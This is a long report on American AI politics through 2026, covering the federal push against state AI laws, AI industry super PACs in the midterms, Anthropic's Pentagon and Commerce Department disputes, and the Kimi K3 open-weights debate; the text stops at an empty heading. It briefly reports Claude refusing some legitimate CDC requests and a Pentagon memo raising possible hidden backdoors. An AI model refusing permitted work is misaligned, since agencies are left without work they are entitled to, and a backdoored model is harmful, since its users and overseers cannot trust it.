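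The order supports this charge with a single example, a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which it says "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal treatment of protected groups. As passed, the law covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and it required their makers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Reducing unequal outcomes can conflict with accuracy. A lender's model might predict defaults accurately and still reject one group more often, and changing it to even out the rejections could make its predictions worse. But the law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, and the order's quotation of that definition begins just after the word "unlawful". The dispute is largely an old one in American civil rights law about whether an unintended unequal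 effect should count as discrimination.

Conservative states also addressed discrimination by AI. Angela Paxton's letter to the Texas senators, quoted in The Dallas Express, listed "preventing discrimination" among the efforts the ban would undo, along with preventing child pornography and protecting private data. The Texas law prohibits AI systems built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect alone is not enough to prove that intent. Republicans who think Colorado's law went too far could point to Texas's as a better model, but preferring one state's law is not a reason to forbid both.

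The charge of ideology fits California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act less well. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and neither regulates what a model says about race or sex. The order could still cover them. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to list state laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs", and also those that might compel developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment. A company could try to describe a transparency law as compelled speech.

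An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump's order told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws, as Cruz had tried to do in the Senate. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to say when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output. The theory is that such changes deceive users.

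Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. The child safety exception addresses the objection most responsible for the ban's defeat. But the order itself does not exempt child safety laws from the task force's lawsuits.

Congress has moved slowly since then. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had opposed SB 1047, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. With a Democrat as co-author, preemption was no longer only a Republican project, and the disagreement was increasingly over what federal protections the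 states would get in exchange. In September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found members of Congress more willing to regulate but no quick path to a law. The same week, some House Democrats asked Republican Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone a recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

### Leading the Future and Public First

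While Congress argued, people in the AI industry prepared to influence congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. A rival network, Public First, followed some months later under two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson. Each network has a separate arm for each party. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describe the networks' aims and donors.

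| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, $1 million; Anthropic, millions to an associated non-profit |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
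| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |

Anthropic, which was by then in its own dispute with the administration, gave to the non-profit on the condition that it not spend the gift on elections. Some people call Public First's campaign spending "Anthropic's money," which is therefore not quite accurate. But a group that receives millions for its other work can put more of what it raises elsewhere into campaigns, so the condition separates the company from the elections less than it seems to.

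Leading the Future used existing partisan disputes to elect people who would vote its way on AI, an unrelated subject that few of its advertisements discussed. Its Republican arm presented Chris Gober, a House candidate in Texas, as a conservative ally of Trump. In New York, its Democratic arm attacked state legislator Alex Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that sells software to the federal immigration police. Manhattan Democrats strongly disliked those police, while Trump's supporters in Texas strongly approved of them.

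Public First also adapted its message but stayed closer to its subject. Early on, it ran advertisements praising Marsha Blackburn, then a candidate for governor of Tennessee, for her efforts to protect children online. In New York, it supported Bores.

### Alex Bores in New York

Bores co-authored the RAISE Act and ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future named him its first target in November 2025, and presented his law as an example of the state rules that it said would slow America down and help China. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says such campaign spending is meant to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who push them.

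That argument was about policy, but the advertisements were about Palantir. Their factual claim was partly true, since Bores had worked there, but he said he left because of the company's contract with the immigration police. The charge was odd coming from this network, because Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's early supporters. Bores used the attacks in his own campaign, telling voters that Trump's rich donors were trying to stop him. That was also partly true, because Brockman had given $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump.

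Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was more than 40% of their primary spending. In June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

The result is hard to read as a verdict on AI regulation. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and he had the endorsement of Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman. Bores lost even though his side spent more. Leading the Future could tell other legislators that a lawmaker who wrote an AI law had been defeated, but Lasher's views on AI were similar. Bores said afterwards that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A losing candidate has reason to think so, but if he is right, the attacks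 were a poor way to discourage other politicians from taking up the issue.

### The November results

Both networks became more careful after New York. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where spending buys goodwill from candidates who would have won anyway.

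When a super PAC network mostly backs likely winners, its success rate is nearly meaningless. Leading the Future was modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC whose spokesman boasted of backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

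Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that had not elected a Democrat to the Senate since 1998. The label tied a candidate to the companies, while earlier labels had usually tied candidates to the companies' critics. On the same night, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

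Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, including Public First's own. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so many of these Republicans might have lost even if nobody had mentioned AI. Anger about data centres is also not the same as support for AI safety laws. People who vote against a data centre are often worried about electricity bills or water, and a law that makes companies test models for dangerous abilities would help with neither.

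The two networks and smaller groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to the count Stan cites. Voters could not always see who had provided the money. Sledge found that Leading the Future had passed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog group said broke disclosure rules. In October, Sam Altman, Brockman's colleague at OpenAI, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

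### What AI company staff gave

In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho and Waldron (2026) examined campaign donations. They found that OpenAI's most generous employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and to groups that supported him, while Brockman was funding the campaign against him. Anthropic employees and executives also gave to Bores's side.

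The largest donors are a small and well-paid part of a company's staff, so the figures do not show what most OpenAI employees think. They are evidence against treating "the AI industry" as having one position, as both supporters and opponents of regulation often do. The employees' gifts also weaken the suspicion that support for safety laws is only a way for Anthropic to hurt its competitors, since they gave against the declared interest of their own employer's president. But their donations were tiny beside the $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz.

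### How advocates of AI safety argue about parties

People who campaign for AI safeguards have been arguing about how to deal with the parties since well before these elections. Many want to stay out of party politics because they fear that if one party comes to oppose AI safety on principle, each new government will undo what the last one did, as happened to Biden's order. They advise using plain and technical language, publishing test results that both sides can trust, briefing Republicans and Democrats together, and not letting any one group own the issue. Some also advise keeping a polite distance from AI ethics, which conservatives associate with the left.

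They often cite gun control as a warning. In this account, Americans mostly discussed it as a way to prevent crime until the 1970s. In 1977, activists took over the National Rifle Association's annual meeting in Cincinnati and turned an organisation concerned with hunting and marksmanship into a defender of the right to bear arms. Gun laws became a test of party loyalty, and state laws diverged, with some states letting people carry guns without a permit and others making it easier to take guns away from dangerous owners.

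The comparison with guns has several weaknesses. A constitutional amendment protects gun ownership, and tens of millions of Americans own guns, many of whom see ownership as part of who they are. Few people feel that way about a company's language model, although some developers of open models may come close. A gun law in Texas has limited effects in New York, but a company that trains one model for the whole country may follow the strictest large state everywhere. Divided states could therefore still produce something like a national AI rule, which is why the industry wants preemption. Even on guns, voters in both parties agree on some measures, such as keeping weapons from people under restraining orders for domestic violence.

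Climate change is the other common warning. Advocates point out that conservatives came to see climate policy as moralizing by people who looked down on them, and that Congress was deadlocked for years afterwards. Tone may have mattered, but so did the threat that carbon limits pose to oil, gas and coal producers, which are concentrated in Republican states and have long supported Republicans. AI companies give to both parties, and people who worry about their children or their jobs live everywhere. A better lesson from climate policy may be that a law passed by one party alone is vulnerable when the other takes power. Democrats passed a very large climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes. Three years later, Republicans cut much of it back in the same budget bill that had at first included the ban on state AI laws.

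That history also bears on the proposal that AI safety advocates ally with one party. A party that adopts a cause will give it time in committee and a place in its platform, and after November 2026 the Democrats have the majorities to do both. But Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and most laws need 60 votes in the Senate. After the SB 1047 veto, Dean Ball warned about AI safety becoming another left-wing cause. That would lose Republicans such as Hawley and Blackburn, without whom the ban on state laws might have passed. A few advocates have wondered whether allying with conservatives would be safer, on the theory that Democrats would be unlikely to repeal restrictions on technology companies just because Republicans had passed them. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, since Democrats also distrust the companies.

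Other advocates would appeal to conservatives by stressing children, faith and arrogant elites in Silicon Valley, and to liberals by stressing corporate power and workers' rights. Some of them worry that populist language about elites will put liberals off. Others reply that Bernie Sanders talks that way all the time. Offering people different reasons is honest if all the reasons are true and the proposal stays the same. It is harder to defend when the reasons are unrelated to the proposal, as when an advertisement about immigration is meant to defeat a legislator who wrote an AI law. It also works less well if each audience expects a different law in return.

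The 2025 Senate vote is the best evidence any of these advocates have, and it does not support strict neutrality. Bannon, Sanders, the governors and the unions together beat a well-funded industry, each for their own reasons, some of them heated, and without agreeing to describe AI in the same technical terms. Passing a law is harder. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that works with both parties, told Woolf he was hopeful because Congress had passed the Take It Down Act earlier that year with wide support and Melania Trump's endorsement. That law aims to stop the spread of sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, which almost nobody was willing to defend. A bill that restricts how companies build their most profitable models will have many more opponents.

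## Anthropic as a political target

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supports more AI regulation than most of its competitors. In October 2025, one of President Trump's advisers accused it of spreading fear to get rules that suited its business. Four months later, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. The first dispute was about state AI laws and the second about a military contract, but the company's opponents described both in partisan terms.

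### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

The quarrel over state laws started with an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. He described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and urged companies to be open about what they were building. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging start-ups.

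Anthropic had certainly lobbied. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, notes that it repeatedly opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws and was the only major AI lab to back California's SB 53. But calling it "principally responsible" for state AI regulation is an exaggeration. States had been passing AI laws since 2019, before Anthropic existed, and in 2024 the company had asked California to weaken SB 1047. SB 53 is also poorly suited to hurting start-ups, because its duty to publish safety plans applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law could still be a subtler kind of regulatory capture, because Anthropic already published such plans and a less careful rival might have to do more to comply.

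Within days Sacks was also criticizing Anthropic on partisan grounds, writing that it had chosen to "position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". According to the cryptocurrency site CryptoRank, he said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024. He also cited the company's articles against the administration's policies on state laws and chip exports, and its hiring of several of President Biden's officials. Sacks also alleged an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Yet SB 53 contains no rules on how a model should treat race, sex or politics.

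Anthropic did hire former Biden officials. The Daily Beast names Tarun Chhabra, from Biden's National Security Council; Elizabeth Kelly, from his National Economic Council; and Ben Buchanan, his AI adviser, who was advising Anthropic. The liberal news site interpreted the hires much as Sacks did, writing that Anthropic had "embraced the fight against the Donbot". Varnham O'Regan, in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*, reports that the hires had already annoyed Trump's AI officials, and that by June 2025 the company was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job.

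Sacks also held the company's supporters against it. When Reid Hoffman, a Democratic donor whose investment firm had put money into Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys", Sacks replied that praise from a leading funder of "dirty tricks against President Trump" was all anyone needed to know. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* names Dustin Moskovitz, another opponent of Trump, as a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. These ties help explain why Trump's officials distrusted the company, but they do not show that it supported state laws to benefit Democrats. Many Republican governors and legislators had opposed the same federal ban.

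Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, extended the charge to safety groups in general. Nolan reports that Krishnan wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex" and described its members as traditional allies of the left who were angry about losing influence.

Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) replied more fully a week after Sacks's first post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He cited a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, Anthropic's praise for Trump's AI Action Plan, and an advisory council that included senior officials from Trump's first term. He wrote that Anthropic preferred one federal standard but could not wait for Congress to pass it. Axios'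 *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) identifies preemption as the real point of friction between Amodei and Sacks.

On "woke AI", Amodei cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude less politically biased than most rival models. Amodei chose this evidence himself, but the *Washington Post*'s test the following June did not single out Claude either.

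### Two limits on military use

On 4 December Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties in Washington. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) describes the visit as an effort to repair relations. On the same day, Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude, and those negotiations led to a much worse quarrel.

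Most of the facts are undisputed and appear in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while both prohibitions were in force.

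In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The first is an engineering claim that the Pentagon could test, but the second involves a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, and an elected government can reasonably object to a supplier making that judgement for it.

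The Pentagon also worried about depending on Anthropic during operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive then questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the company had raised concerns about the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode created "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

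Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it did not, he threatened to label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable. Amodei publicly refused the demand on 26 February. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

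### Testing the label "woke"

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump announced the ban in a social media post. He called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and said they were putting American lives at risk. He ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth followed with a post about "corporate virtue-signaling" and "defective altruism", a pun on effective altruism. He labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, including work unrelated to defence.

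On 1 March Sacks reposted Marc Andreessen's 2024 claim that Biden's staff wanted to limit AI to two or three big companies under government control. Sacks added that those officials had gone to work for Anthropic after Biden's term ended. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, the post drew nearly 60 million views. The group's vice president, Dan Schneider, connected the post to grants that he said Biden's administration had awarded for algorithms to eliminate right-leaning media. Within three days, people were discussing two clauses in a military contract as part of the older argument about censorship.

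Neither of Anthropic's limits concerned race, sex or what Claude wrote about politics, the usual subjects of complaints about "woke AI". Michael's memo justifying the designation warned of possible "hidden biases or backdoors", but Lin found almost nothing in the government's records to explain that concern. The government's lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version instead of the government one, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident supports a complaint that the commercial version was too cautious, but not that it was politically progressive.

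Anthropic's supporters in court are further evidence against the label. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, joined a brief with the Foundation for American Innovation, which had defended open models against Anna Eshoo in 2022. Opposition to mass surveillance of Americans has never been confined to the left, though not all of these supporters endorsed Anthropic's limits. Many objected mainly to how the government had punished the company.

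Trump and Hegseth also made an argument that doesn't depend on the label. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. "Pause Giant AI Experiments", the 2023 open letter, had objected to "unelected tech leaders" in nearly the same words. A supplier that must approve exceptions during a war has some power over the war. The usual remedy is to buy from someone else, and both Anthropic and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so.

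OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater" and attributed Anthropic's treatment partly to its failure to support Trump. Both sides thus gave partisan explanations for a dispute that had begun over contract terms.

### The court rulings

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. But the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to pause the designation under the other law. As MeriTalk reported, the judges saw a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company on one side and the military's supply of AI during an active conflict on the other. The courts' later rulings also conflict:

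| | District court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
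| Result | Struck down the designation, the federal ban and the order to contractors | Upheld Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |

One disagreement was over what Anthropic could do to Claude once the military had it. Lin found that the company could not see, change or shut down a deployed model, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The D.C. Circuit's majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using models "trapped in amber". The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought they were irrelevant under the 2018 law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as covering deception and sabotage, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms.

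The courts also disagreed about whether the government would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin pointed out that the limits had caused no alarm for two years, and that no one mentioned a supply chain risk until the talks became public. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons. Officials are unlikely to have believed that Anthropic might sabotage their systems, because on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

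The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. That is plausible, because Anthropic had supported regulation for years without losing its military work. But Lin's narrower finding concerned the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the talks. And while the refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, it does not explain why the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had to stop using it too.

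The judges did not divide neatly by party. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) notes that Trump appointed both members of the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

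### The June 2026 shutdown

While the lawsuits continued, Anthropic had a separate dispute with the Commerce Department. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most powerful public model. Three days later, the department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

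The government cited national security. Officials had some reason for concern, because Anthropic had earlier withheld a Mythos model from the general public because of its hacking abilities, and Fable 5 was the first model of that class available to ordinary customers.

Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. It argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability in question, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order did little to keep the capability from foreign attackers, who could use a competitor's model.

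The evidence that the order also had a political motive is circumstantial, though the suspicion is natural after February. The order applied only to Anthropic's models, and it was compulsory, although ten days earlier Trump had signed an order making government review of new models voluntary. But in April the White House had held what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with Amodei about Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency was already using the model. Concern about a new and very capable model is enough to explain why officials acted, but not why they chose a rule that the company could not apply to individual users.

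### Critics who doubt Anthropic's sincerity

Some conservatives attacked Anthropic on grounds other than its politics. After the company refused to sign an industry letter in favour of open-weight models, Bokhari (2026), in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, wrote in *The American Conservative* that its "real motives may be considerably more self-serving" than public safety. He summed up its position with a joke from social media: "Guns are dangerous, so only I should be allowed to have them." Sacks made the same charge about Anthropic's commercial motives, but with references to Biden. The charge deserves an answer because a company that sells access to closed models does gain from limits on open ones, but that gain does not show that its warnings are false.

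Critics on the left made a similar charge. 404 Media accused Amodei of grovelling to Trump in his October statement and called Clark's essay "self-serving sci-fi speculation". It said many of the AI industry's critics would agree with Sacks that frightening talk about AI makes the companies seem more valuable and helps them influence regulation. But it thought the argument would be more convincing from someone other than Sacks and Elon Musk, who it said had found a better way to shape policy for their own benefit by working for the president.

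Some people who want much stricter limits on AI also distrust Anthropic. Max Winga works for ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI. He wrote in a forum comment (Winga) that safety research "safety-washes" companies that are racing to build dangerous systems. Anthropic's critics therefore include people who think it exaggerates the danger of AI and people who think it adds to that danger, and neither criticism depends on calling the company "woke".

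### Effects on customers and other safety groups

The clearest effect was on federal use. Within a week of Trump's post, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Department of Health and Human Services and several other agencies had cut off Claude or begun to do so. They were following a presidential order, so the cutoffs show the effect of the ban, not of the label attached to it.

The measures also alarmed private customers. More than 100 companies asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic predicted that it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. It later put the cost at billions in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s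 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). These are the company's own figures, from a lawsuit in which it had to show harm, and they cover sales it had expected but did not make, or feared losing. Anthropic could lose that much business and still grow, since its annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in the nine months before October 2025.

This evidence doesn't show whether voters changed their minds about Anthropic. Testing that would require asking Democrats and Republicans the same question about the company before and after February 2026. The view count on Sacks's post measures only how far his message spread. Even a drop in Republicans' opinion of the company would be hard to attribute to the word "woke", because Trump also accused the company of endangering soldiers in the post where he used it.

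The evidence that the attacks damaged other advocates of AI safety is only anecdotal. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that leading AI companies give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access that employees have. Lisa Carr, a conservative blogger, dismissed METR's members as "his friends, of course". *Woke Elitists Won't Save Us From AI* (Welborn, 2026), published on the conservative site HotAir, reproduced part of her post. It is fair to ask whether METR is independent of Anthropic, and its funding and contracts would help answer that question, though calling its staff "woke" would not.

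Winga saw the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning to experts who step "out of their lane into partisan politics". He added that technical safety research was suffering because the public associated it with stopping chatbots from "saying bad words". This is one campaigner's impression, and the association predates the Pentagon dispute. Opponents of SB 1047 were already attacking effective altruists in 2024, and Krishnan had tied safety groups to the left four months before Trump's post.

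The government still dealt with Anthropic. On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, Trump signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei and other executives. The accord's outside audits are close to what Amodei had proposed that month.

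## The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones, and planned to publish its weights. Over the next two weeks, Trump administration officials threatened sanctions, Nvidia and Microsoft led a public letter defending open-weight models, Anthropic declined to sign it, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. Supporters and opponents of restricting Chinese models both said they were protecting American leadership in AI, and both groups included Republicans.

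### The release of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end web coding. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text overall, at roughly 40 percent lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Moonshot said it would publish the weights on 27 July. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the American and British testing institutes found the model's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models. Kimi K3 was therefore a serious commercial rival to American models, but it was weaker evidence that attackers would soon get the best hacking tools for free.

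David Sacks, the former AI czar and co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called the results "concerning" the day after the release. He said America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Others drew different lessons. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, while Gary Marcus compared $1 trillion of American investment in AI with what China had spent and called for a congressional investigation.

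Sacks had a point about delays. An order had led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June, and the government had recently made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. But such orders mainly affect who may use a finished model, and American developers faced few binding rules on how they trained the next one. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus also rejects the idea that China is closing the gap because America regulates AI too much.

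### Talk of a ban and accusations of copying

Officials had considered restricting Chinese models since 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed firm, and Malay Mail (2026) notes that the government is likely to refuse one. The department also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. The White House considered an order that would have made American companies guarantee the security of any Chinese model they hosted and accept liability for breaches. Advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked these plans, but The Decoder writes that Kimi K3 and White House staff changes helped the plans' supporters regain influence.

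Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban on the models themselves would be very hard to enforce because people can download and copy the weights. The government had softer options. *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of the Axios report, lists purchasing rules, the threat of the Entity List and public pressure on companies.

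Alleged copying offered another possible ground for sanctions. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so that the new model learns to give similar answers at much lower cost. In an interview quoted in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that the government could sanction foreign companies if their models were "stealing from our great companies". Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, also described Chinese distillation as theft of intellectual property. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips as well as distilling American models, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong* reports that the Commerce Department was formally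 investigating Chinese firms' access to American chips.

American companies had already made specific complaints about distillation. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic said DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs had run a campaign to extract Claude's abilities, and in June it accused Alibaba of the largest such operation it knew of. The claim about Kimi K3 was less certain. Several people told Masnick they did not see how Moonshot could have distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5, which had been available only briefly. Their doubts do not rule out copying from older models.

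OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile warning officials about powerful open-weight models in general. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that both companies, which mostly sell access to closed models, stood to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. An OpenAI spokesperson nevertheless said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but a reason for a national framework to evaluate new models. Chinese state media interpreted the talk of a ban as a sign of weakness. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), in the *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who attributed it to fear of losing technological "hegemony".

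### The Nvidia letter

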